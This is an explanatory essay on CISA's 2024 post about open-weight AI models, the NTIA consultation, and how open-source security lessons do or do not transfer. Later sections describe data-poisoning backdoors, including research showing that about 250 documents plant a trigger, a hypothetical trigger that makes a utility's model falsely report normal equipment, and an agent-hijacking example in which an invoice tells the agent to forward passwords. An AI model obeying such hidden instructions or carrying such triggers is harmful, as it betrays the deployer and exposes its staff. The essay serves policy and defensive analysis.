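# CISA's position on open-source AI and the lessons of open-source software security

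## The CISA post and the 2024 debate over publishing model weights

On 29 July 2024, Jack Cable and Aeva Black, officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published a short blog post titled *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*. They argued that the debate over AI models that anyone can download should draw on decades of experience with open-source software, whose source code anyone may use, study, modify and share. The post appeared near the end of a federal consultation on whether the United States should restrict these models.

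CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and works to protect the country's critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, from attack. It has little power to compel anyone in the software business. In an interview for Intel's *Inside CISA*, Cable said that the agency mostly lacks "concrete authorities" and works with private companies on a voluntary basis. For example, CISA and an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, wrote a set of security levels for package repositories, the services from which developers download shared software components. Repository operators may adopt or ignore these levels.

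Both authors worked on open source at CISA. Cable was a senior technical adviser. All Things Open's conference page, *Jack Cable*, says he wrote CISA's roadmap for open-source security and, in an earlier Senate job, was the principal author of the Securing Open Source Software Act. Black joined the agency as Open Source Security Lead, as Matt Hartman announced in *CISA Welcomes Aeva Black*, and went on to head its open-source security section. In an earlier piece, *Open Source Software Must Start with Secure Code*, Cable and Black called themselves and their colleagues "big fans of open source software", which is relevant context for the later post.

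### What publishing the weights does

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs serve the chosen objective. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a company keeps the weights private, customers send it text and get answers back, and the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

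In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, described the effects of publishing a model's weights. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) at a small fraction of the cost of building one. They can use the same technique to remove its safeguards. They can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. This also means the developer can no longer see how the model is used.

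The developer also cannot take the weights back. It can delete the file from its own site, and a sharing platform such as Hugging Face can remove its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights has a complete working model and can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders send pieces of a file to one another and no single party controls the distribution. However, NTIA noted that legal takedown requests are more effective against very large models than against models that fit on a laptop, because very large models tend to run in commercial data centres. Publication also does not guarantee an audience. The code-hosting company GitHub (2024) pointed out to the government that most of what people post online stays obscure until a platform or a viral link spreads it.

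AI models vary in how open they are. NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2024) placed the model behind ChatGPT among the closed ones, with limited or no public access to their inner workings. Mixtral is an open-weight model, meaning that the public can download its weights, whether or not the developer also releases the code and training data. CISA and NTIA call such models "open foundation models" because "open source AI" had no settled definition in 2024. EleutherAI, a research group, was at the most open end of the range, publishing its GPT-Neo models together with The Pile, the dataset it had trained them on. Researchers studying how language models memorise their training data, and the harm this can do, wrote that they could not have done the work without both the models and the dataset.

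A developer can also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers, releasing a model in stages, or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses. Meta's licence terms for Llama 2, for instance, ban illegal activity and deliberate deception. NTIA observed that such terms can be hard to enforce.

### From the executive order to the post

The consultation began with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. He directed the Secretary of Commerce to gather views, report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and recommend policy. The order's definition covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The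 order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024, set a deadline of 27 March, and received 332 comments. CISA also responded, but after the public deadline, in a document NTIA dates to May 2024. Cable and Black summarise the response in their post and encourage readers to read it in full. NTIA quotes a passage from it in its endnotes.

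The sources' dates do not quite agree. A defence-industry news page in Quebec lists CISA's post under 29 July 2024, and NTIA (2024) announced its report in a press release dated 30 July. Cable and Black write that CISA had responded to NTIA "last month", which would mean June if they were writing in late July, but NTIA dates the response to May. They may have drafted the post in June and waited some weeks for the agency to clear it, though this is a guess and the argument does not depend on it.

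### What the commenters wanted

Most of the commenters accepted marginal risk as the standard, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology, such as search engines. Meta and the advocacy group Public Knowledge asked for it. The commenters disagreed about how to act while nobody could measure that risk well.

In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to get better at predicting when highly capable AI would arrive. It also estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year and a half. With that lag, officials can look for dangerous abilities in closed models and decide what to do before anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable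 model.

Commenters disagreed about how long that warning would last. Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models, told NTIA that an open model had once taken about 28 months to approach a closed one, but that Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight. Caleb Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap again. Like CISA, Withers compared open-weight models with open-source software, finding some of the same benefits and some important differences.

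OpenAI gave a concrete example to support keeping weights private. It had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through the company. The example also supports the other side, since these hackers had chosen closed models when open ones were available.

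The data company Databricks told NTIA that the benefits of open weights "substantially outweigh the marginal risks" and that the government should allow them "even at the frontier level". It saw a prohibition as the biggest danger because it would harm competition, science and transparency. GitHub argued more narrowly that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. It conceded that malicious use of open-weight models adds some risk, because users can leave out the filters and monitoring that commercial providers usually supply. But it wanted analysts to consider whom the weights help. States can train powerful models themselves, but smaller groups and individuals may not be able to, so a published model could make a difference to them. Even then, the model is only one link in the chain of actions that leads to harm.

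(Commercial interest lines up rather neatly with opinion here. OpenAI sells access to closed models, and GitHub makes its living from hosting shared code. That does not make either of them wrong.)

In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, Daniel Castro (2024) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, recalled the American fight over encryption in the 1990s. The United States then restricted exports of strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann created Pretty Good Privacy, an open-source program that let anyone encrypt messages with keys stronger than the export rules allowed. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. According to Castro, policymakers came to see that the controls did nothing to keep encryption from criminals and left honest users and American companies worse off. He concluded that government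 should regulate particular high-risk uses of AI and not restrict the sharing of models. He also argued that if American firms could not publish open models, foreign firms would.

The precedent is good evidence that a government cannot recall a useful file after its release, but weaker evidence about whether a government can prevent the release. One programmer could create Pretty Good Privacy, whereas training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, according to a figure NTIA cites, and few organisations can spend that much. A rule aimed at a handful of large developers would therefore have had a better chance of working than export controls on encryption did, at least until a developer elsewhere published an equally good model. GitHub pointed out that government-backed teams in China and the United Arab Emirates had already released models with more than 100 billion parameters.

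The main disagreement was over the burden of proof. GitHub wanted evidence of harm before any restriction. NTIA acknowledged that such evidence might arrive only after a dangerous model had been released, when nobody could withdraw it. But acting earlier would mean restricting a useful technology based on a forecast. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security took a middle position. It did not ask for export controls in 2024, but it urged the government to have them ready in case models with serious biological capabilities appeared.

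In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047 without waiting for federal action. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Opponents feared that it would discourage developers from releasing weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of how risky their uses were.

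### The post's argument

Cable and Black open with the two questions that had dominated the debate, whether open models speed up innovation or arm adversaries, and reply that open-source software went through similar arguments in the 1990s. They then say that CISA sees "significant value" in open-weight models, for cybersecurity as well as for competition and innovation. Drawing on CISA's response to NTIA, they recommend learning from existing work on software security and continuing to promote responsible release while reducing the harms.

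Cable and Black's case for learning from open-source software starts with its economic value. They cite a paper from Harvard and the University of Toronto that put the cost of producing the world's open-source software at $4.15 billion and the value it creates at $8.8 trillion, about two thousand times as much. Because a resource that everyone uses and few people pay for can decay, they want companies that build on open-source software to help maintain it, and companies that build on open models to do the same. They add that security professionals have generally come to favour publishing tools that help both attackers and defenders.

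The post recommends that platforms distributing models, weights or training data work towards the security framework CISA had co-written for package repositories. Toolmakers should make it possible to trace what went into a model. Model developers should bring in varied viewpoints early and treat safety as a core concern throughout.

The second half of the post depends on a distinction between deliberate and unwanted harms. A harm is deliberate if the deployer, the person or organisation that runs the model, seeks it. Cable and Black's examples are a cyberattack and sexual images of a real person made without that person's consent. Unwanted harms are those the deployer would rather avoid, such as a security flaw in a model that a power company relies on.

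The definition classifies a harm by what the deployer wants, which has some odd consequences. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model to answer patients' questions, and an outsider tricks it into revealing medical records. The harm counts as unwanted because the hospital is the deployer and did not intend it. If the outsider downloads the same weights and uses them to write malicious software, he is the deployer and the harm is deliberate. By this logic, a criminal who talks ChatGPT into helping with a fraud causes an unwanted harm, since OpenAI runs the model and does not want it used that way. Cable and Black do not make this point, though it explains much of the dispute over publishing weights. Publishing them lets anyone become the deployer, including people the safeguards were meant to stop.

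GitHub had drawn nearly the same distinction in March, between malicious and reckless use. The word "reckless" implies that the deployer is at fault, whereas CISA's definition can also cover a careful hospital that suffers a leak anyway. GitHub also claimed that open weights add no risk in reckless use compared with closed models. CISA came close to this claim in the response NTIA quotes, where it judged that responsibly developed open models are likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse, on the whole, than models the public cannot audit. In its post, CISA wrote more cautiously that public study and verification "can help secure" open models.

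Cable and Black expect malicious deployers to get around many protections inside a model, so for deliberate harms they emphasise defences outside it, such as software built to withstand common attacks and support for victims of abuse. They are more optimistic about preventing unwanted harms, because the deployer also wants the safeguards to work. They ask developers to build in security from the start, and they favour openness about training data as well as weights, so that outsiders can check a model for flaws.

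Cable and Black don't propose restricting the release of weights, or a binding rule of any kind. Their closest suggestion, aimed at sexual images, is to discourage developers from training certain abilities into models meant for wide distribution. They write that developers who publish weights without the training data "have a responsibility" to make the outputs safe, but they don't say who would enforce it. They also leave open whether any model could be so dangerous that its developer should keep the weights private.

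## Deliberate misuse and the comparison with open security tools

In 2024 there was little evidence about hacking with AI, so Cable and Black borrowed from an older dispute. Security professionals have argued for decades over whether to publish dual-use tools, which serve both defenders and attackers. Cable and Black write that the general view in the field now favours publishing. Set out in steps, their argument is:

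1. Publishing security tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
2. Attackers often get hold of such tools whether or not anyone publishes them.
3. Open-weight models resemble these tools closely enough for the same to be true of them.
4. So society can gain from dual-use AI that is open.

They never state the third step, though their conclusion depends on it. They admit that nobody can foresee every use of AI, and claim only that we "can stand to benefit" from open dual-use tools. That claim could hold even if a particular model did more harm than good.

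The consensus is also open to some doubt. Cable and Black give no figures to support it, and the people who hold it are mostly professional defenders, who use the tools every week. A dentist's office with no security staff faces the same attackers but benefits less from the tools.

### Metasploit and an open-weight model

Metasploit is probably the best-known tool of this kind. H. D. Moore released it in 2003, and it grew into a free, open-source collection of ready-made attacks. The user picks a module written for a known flaw in a particular program, enters a target's address, and chooses the code to run there if the attack succeeds. Criminals can use it to break into a company, but the company's own testers can use it first to find an unpatched server and fix it. NTIA mentions Metasploit as a free tool that is important for adversary emulation, which means rehearsing a real attacker's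 methods.

Publishing Metasploit modules favours defenders largely because most modules target flaws that are already public and have a fix. A new module gives attackers a shortcut, but it also shows everyone what to repair, and it becomes less useful as people install the fix.

An open-weight model demands less skill than Metasploit, whose users have to work out which flaw a target has and know what to do once inside. A model can do much of that itself. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government evaluators had Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated network. The steps ran from reconnaissance, through stealing credentials and moving between machines, to extracting data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2, which the evaluators had considered the most capable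 open-weight model at hacking as of June 2026. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps need more specialist knowledge, so the gap in ability is probably wider than the difference in step counts. Still, someone who could do none of this by hand could have the model attempt it.

Cost is a point in favour of those who defend the model's open release. Metasploit runs on an ordinary laptop, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, or about 1.4 terabytes for the weights alone. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of those parameters for each piece of text it produces, which saves computation, but the operator still has to store them all. A state or a well-funded gang could buy the necessary servers, but a petty criminal would have to rent them.

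Metasploit is a library of code for attacking known flaws. It has no safeguards, and the security profession accepted it on those terms. Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but a user can train the refusals away, leaving the model without safeguards too. Whether this matters depends on what the model can do without its refusals. An attack on a known flaw stops working once the flaw is patched, but a model that can find unknown flaws remains useful to attackers even after everyone has installed the latest updates.

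Language models differ from open security tools most in their range of uses. Metasploit is a tool for security work, whereas people also use language models to draft contracts and summarise medical papers. Most people who download a language model have no interest in breaking into anything, so the balance between attackers and defenders is only a small part of the effect of publishing one. A full assessment has to include the ordinary economic benefits, which is presumably why Cable and Black cite two very large sums of money.

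### What the $4.15 billion and the $8.8 trillion measure

Cable and Black's two sums come from a Harvard study. Frank Nagle, one of its three authors, explains them in a passage quoted in *Questioning the Value of Open Source Software*. The $4.15 billion is what it would cost society to rewrite the most widely used open-source packages once if they were deleted. The $8.8 trillion is what it would cost if open-source software did not exist and every company had to write for itself every package it uses. These measures are more specific than the cost of open-source software and the value it creates.

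Both figures are therefore replacement costs, which the researchers estimated from the amount of code and the price of programmers' labour. They left out operating systems, as The Stack, a technology news site, reported, so the totals are too low. But the $8.8 trillion overstates what companies would spend, because a company without open-source software would often buy a commercial product or go without one rather than rewrite everything itself.

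The ratio between the two sums, roughly two thousand to one, mostly reflects how many companies use the same package, so it is not a return on investment. The same method would give absurd results for AI. If ten thousand companies used an open-weight model that cost $100 million to train, the method would value the model at $1 trillion, although hardly any of them would have trained their own. They would have paid OpenAI or one of its competitors instead, so the real saving would be the difference in price.

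The study supports the claim that sharing software can save a great deal of duplicated work. It did not cover AI models or subtract the damage from attacks that exploit open-source code. It is not evidence about whether publishing a hacking tool, or a model that can act as one, helps defenders more than attackers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Withers accepts that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source code, such as close study and freedom from a single supplier. But he distinguishes the risk of flaws from the risk of misuse. Publishing the code of ordinary software helps protect its users because more people can find and repair flaws. With a powerful model, there is also a risk that operators will misuse it in ways that endanger other people, and publishing the weights generally increases that risk.

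Deliberate misuse of an open-weight model differs from a software vulnerability mainly in how repair works. If someone finds a hole in an open-source web server, the maintainers publish a fix, and nearly everyone who runs the server wants it. A criminal with his own copy of an open-weight model will refuse the fix and keep the version that does what he asks.

Withers adds that refusal training has largely failed to remove the underlying abilities and is easy to reverse. Users can also add knowledge to a model through further training. In 2024 he thought models were poor at sophisticated hacking partly because there were few public exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) and little public documentation of how people develop them. A state with a private collection of such material could train a downloaded model on it and produce a more dangerous model than the one the developer tested.

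OpenAI (2024), in its comment to NTIA, used the example of state-backed hackers to raise a related objection, that a developer cannot monitor or cut off the users of a published model. But the objection was mostly about future models. The company conceded that this loss of control had "limited consequences" at the time, since it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky.

Those models have started to appear. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned that open models' growing hacking ability poses "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

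Closed models can be misused too, as people who favour open weights can point out. Instructions for getting round a closed model's refusals circulate online, and some providers let customers fine-tune their models. NTIA notes that the sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, one of the best-publicised cases of its kind, came from a closed model. Keeping weights private therefore does not prevent abuse, but open and closed models still differ in how well misuse can be controlled. NTIA found that the measures closed providers use against misuse do not work reliably once the weights are public.

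The reply has become stronger in one respect. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its effort to secure important software, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like its Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to about 50 partners instead. So a leading developer of closed models did not trust its own filters either, but because it had not published the weights, it could still choose who got the model.

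The second step of Cable and Black's argument, that attackers will often get the tools anyway, is harder to judge for AI than for Metasploit. A competent attacker can write an exploit from the public description of a flaw, but he can't train a leading AI model on his own. To use one, he must steal it, trick a closed service into helping, or wait for another developer to publish something as good. The British institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, so the wait is short. The argument is reasonable for a single developer deciding whether to publish, since holding back changes little if a rival publishes soon afterward, but it is circular for developers as a group, because attackers get the models anyway only if someone keeps publishing them.

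### Testing the remedies

Cable and Black first suggest more research into limiting abuse as a remedy for deliberate harms, which are those the deployer seeks. For sexual images made without consent, they also suggest filtering the training data and supporting the victims, while for hacking their remedy is better software.

Supporting victims and stopping the image from spreading have the advantage that they don't depend on which model made it. NTIA identifies the image's spread as part of what determines the harm.

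Filtering training data is less certain to help. NTIA explains that models trained on pornography can produce abusive images realistic enough to pass for photographs, so removing pornography from the data should reduce the risk. But it also notes that a user needs only a set of images to fine-tune an open model to produce such material. Filtering makes abuse less convenient and probably deters casual users, but a determined user can restore the ability.

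Cable and Black did not propose filtering for hacking. Moonshot tried it anyway, and announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) set the decision against growing fears that autonomous AI could turbocharge hacking. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

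| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3 intact. One likely reason is that much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. Another is that Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much further training, so the cuts could hardly have affected what Kimi K3 had already learned. A developer that filtered from the beginning might do better.

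Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, a narrower goal than making the model harmless. By its own measurements it succeeded, because the released model scored below DeepSeek's and the other version would have scored above it. An attacker can still download DeepSeek's model instead.

None of these scores measures the balance between attack and defence. Professional testers exploit flaws too, so a weaker model is less useful to both attackers and defenders. The test also doesn't show how much effort it would take to train the missing skill back in. Withers's argument suggests that the effort would depend on access to good exploits, and Metasploit's public modules are an obvious first source.

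### Secure software and the pace of repair

Cable and Black hope to counter hacking mainly through Secure by Design, CISA's principle that makers should build security into a product from the start instead of leaving it to customers. They say the best approach to all forms of threats, including those that AI enables, is software that resists the most common classes of flaw. This works against every attacker, whichever model they use and however they got it. OpenAI had made a similar point in its comment, writing that if a future model posed severe risks, making an open release safer might depend on strengthening the world outside the model.

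Project Glasswing gives some idea of how far existing software is from that standard. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet runs on, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would deserve it. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that would have let someone forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity, so that a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

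CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can’t easily solve* reported that Anthropic had disclosed 502 of the flaws to maintainers, while Anthropic gives 530. Both put the number patched at 75. Maintainers had not yet heard about most of the six thousand flaws, so they can't be faulted for leaving those unpatched. The count was also early, because maintainers customarily get 90 days before the finder publishes the details, and it may be low, because some fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were too few people to make the repairs. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

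A later count doesn't suggest that the shortage has gone away. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that 5,087 flaws in 680 projects had been disclosed by 2 November and 629 of them, about one in eight, had been patched. These numbers cover every level of severity and several Claude models, so they don't continue the May series. More than half of the reports went out without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some will turn out to be false alarms that need no patch.

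Companies that repair their own code move faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Open-source projects seem to be held back more by a lack of people than by a lack of tools. Cable, who had left CISA by then, told CyberScoop that years of underinvestment in open-source software were "finally starting to catch up to us".

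The dashboard also offers some support for Secure by Design. About two-thirds of the official vulnerability records it lists are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allocated memory or uses memory it has already freed. CISA promoted memory-safe languages such as Rust, which can prevent most of these errors. The sample leans towards the kinds of projects and flaws Anthropic looked for, so the true share of memory errors among all vulnerabilities may be lower. Secure by Design is also a principle for building new software, so it does little for old code until someone rewrites it.

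The Glasswing evidence both supports and weakens Cable and Black's argument. A dual-use AI tool helped defenders enormously, as they predicted, but it was a closed model, and its developer gave it to chosen defenders first. OpenAI had suggested something similar in 2024, by analogy with the custom of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. None of the counts records how many flaws attackers found or used, so they can't show which side gains more. They show that finding flaws has become much quicker than fixing them, which favours attackers because they only need to find a flaw. Open models are four to seven months behind, so defenders who get early access have a real head start, but at the patching rates of 2026 many volunteer projects would still have known flaws when it ended.

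## Unwanted harms, model repositories and training data

Unlike an attacker, a water utility that downloads an open-weight model has good reason to keep the model's safeguards and to switch to a safer version if the developer publishes one. Cable and Black are optimistic about unwanted harms because of this difference. The debate had until then focused mostly on malicious deployers, but the two officials thought unwanted harms "equally deserving of attention".

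But wanting protection doesn't help a deployer much if it can't see the danger. Suppose a utility serving a mid-sized city downloads an open-weight model from a sharing platform and runs it on its own servers. The model reads maintenance reports, sensor logs and email from contractors, and drafts work orders for staff to approve, but it doesn't control any pumps. Neither of the two people in the utility's IT department has ever trained a model.

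### What ordinary software practices would catch

In February 2024, CISA (2024) announced the voluntary security framework that Cable and Black recommend to AI platforms. Cable and Steindler (2024), in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, rank repositories from level 0, which has very little security, to level 3, which they call "more aspirational", especially for small repositories. They want every repository to work towards at least level 1. The levels are divided into four tracks, and the table lists some of the measures in each.

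| Track | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Verified email addresses; optional multi-factor login | Compulsory multi-factor login for critical packages; checks for leaked passwords | Compulsory multi-factor login for all maintainers |
| Authorization | Access keys limited to particular packages | Separate roles for managing users and publishing | Short-lived access keys; support for build provenance |
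| General capabilities | A policy for reporting flaws; steps against look-alike names | Malware scanning; a ban on replacing a published version | Regular security reviews; a public log of events |
| Command-line tools | Installation of an exact version or file | Warnings about known flaws | Component inventories; automatic upgrades where possible |

Most of these measures would work for models with little change. If a criminal steals the password to the developer's account and tries to upload altered weights, multi-factor login should stop him by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If he publishes a malicious model under a name one letter away from the real one, the rules on look-alike names may catch it before someone at the utility downloads it by mistyping the name.

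The utility can also check the file itself. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight changes it. If the utility records the hash of the copy it approved, its software can reject any file with a different hash. This protects later downloads better than the first, which the utility needs to check against a trustworthy hash from another source.

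Cable and Steindler don't list a separate requirement that makers sign their packages. The closest item is build provenance, a record of how someone built a package and from what source. For a model, the equivalent would be a record of the training run.

Cable and Black also want toolmakers to add artifact composition analysis, which examines a finished file to find out what it contains. A downloaded model usually comes with settings files and sometimes scripts, and some older formats for storing weights can carry program code that runs when the user opens the file. A scanner can find and block such code.

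A component inventory, or software bill of materials (SBOM), helps with flaws discovered later. If researchers find a hole in a library that the utility's model depends on, the utility can look the library up in its inventory instead of searching every server. According to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), this shortens response time significantly. The utility still has to install the fix, which can be awkward near industrial equipment. CISA's *Improving Security of Open Source Software in Operational Technology and Industrial Control* warns that an update may disrupt other software that depends on the library, or the operation itself.

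The practices borrowed from open-source software security would catch many problems. They work because the danger in each case is a wrong file, a stolen account or code with a known flaw.

### Backdoors learned in training

Suppose that, a year before the utility downloaded the model, someone published a few hundred web pages in which a particular phrase always precedes a false report that equipment is working normally. The developer collected these pages along with much of the rest of the web and trained the model on them. The finished model behaves well until the phrase appears in a maintenance report.

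This model would pass every check in the table. The developer's account is secure and the hash matches, because the developer did publish this file. The file contains no malicious code for the scanner to find, and the libraries listed in the inventory have nothing wrong with them.

A backdoor in source code consists of instructions that a programmer can read, though people do miss them. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems, only because logins had slowed slightly. Once he had found it, other programmers could work out what it did and remove it. Nobody can inspect a model's weights in the same way, because training spreads what the model learns over billions of numbers, and a backdoor's trigger and effect are not written there as instructions a programmer could read.

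This would matter less if planting a backdoor took an enormous amount of text. Until recently, researchers tended to assume that it did, and they measured poisoned text as a share of the training data, commonly 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team came mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

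The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce nonsense.

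The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity (how unpredictable a text is) of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked for every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. At the old figure of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

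Souly and colleagues found that poisoning the largest models took about the same number of documents as poisoning the smallest, even though the largest were trained on over twenty times as much clean text. They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, since a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same few hundred pages.

This is limited evidence about the risk to the utility. The team chose gibberish as the effect because it is easy to measure, and the false maintenance report in the example is subtler than anything they tried. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, has over two hundred times as many parameters as the team's largest model. More importantly, they did not test whether such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

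They did find the same pattern when they poisoned that later stage directly. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the company's own fine-tuning service. Poisoning is therefore not a special weakness of open weights. A utility that bought access to a closed model would be exposed too, and would have even less to inspect. (Its supplier could at least withdraw the bad model from every customer at once.)

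### Would public training data be enough?

Cable and Black suggest that a developer could train on publicly available data, or in a way the public can verify, so that others can "gain confidence" that the model has no backdoors. Their cautious wording is warranted because training data can be too large for anyone to read in full. The 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, and a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 1,500 years to read them.

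Software can search faster than people can read. It would easily find pages of random gibberish but have more trouble with fluent, plausible pages about pumps. Some attacks may leave nothing obvious to find. Souly and colleagues cite work in which researchers taught a model a response to a particular prompt that never appeared in the training data.

A poisoned model is harder to repair than source code with a backdoor. A programmer who finds a backdoor can delete it and rebuild the program, often in minutes. A developer can delete 250 poisoned documents just as quickly, but this doesn't fix a model that has already learned from them. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from scratch, which can be expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train.

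Further training on clean text is a cheaper but less certain way to remove a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it, but they didn't think they had enough cases to explain why.

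Publishing training data also doesn't prove that it is the data the developer used. The direct way to check is to repeat the training, but hardly anyone who would want to check can afford to do so.

Public data is still useful. Once someone suspects a particular trigger, anyone can search the data for it in hours. Defenders also act second, as Souly and colleagues point out, because the attacker must choose the poisoned text before defenders inspect the data and the model. The German experiment also supports openness. The team ran it on Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, which had released the code and copies of the model saved throughout its training. This let the team start from the halfway point and train for a few hundred steps without paying for a full run. A developer with such copies might also be able to return to one saved before the poison and resume training from there.

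The utility would do none of this work itself. It would depend on universities, security firms and larger users to examine the data, much as it already depends on strangers to read its web server's source code. Public data makes this scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

A separate question is how much training data a developer must publish to call a model open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was still drafting a definition for AI when Cable and Black wrote, and finished it in October 2024. The AI definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must say where to get any data that is public or for sale, but doesn't have to release data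 it can't share, such as medical records.

That is a sensible test of whether people can study and adapt a model, but it is weak at detecting backdoors. Two models, one trained with the same 250 documents and one without them, would be equivalent for nearly every purpose, and an accurate and complete description of the data could still fail to show which one the utility had. A model can therefore meet the definition and still fall short of the public verification Cable and Black had in mind.

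### The developer's responsibility

Cable and Black say developers who withhold a model's training data are responsible for making its outputs safe, because users then have limited ability to understand the model or to find and correct its flaws. Secure by Design is based on the same idea that responsibility falls on whoever has the information.

This requires more of developers than open-source software usually does. Common open-source licences disclaim all warranties, which is tolerable partly because users can inspect the code. A developer who withholds the training data still disclaims all warranties but gives users less to inspect, so on that view the extra duty is fair. It is less clear why publishing the data should reduce the duty much, at least for the utility, which could not read the data anyway.

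Tests of agent hijacking suggest that some developers have taken the duty more seriously than others. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account, to carry out tasks. An attacker hijacks one by hiding instructions in something it will read. For example, a contractor's invoice to the utility might contain an instruction to forward staff passwords. The attack can work without a backdoor if the model confuses the text it is reading with orders from its owner.

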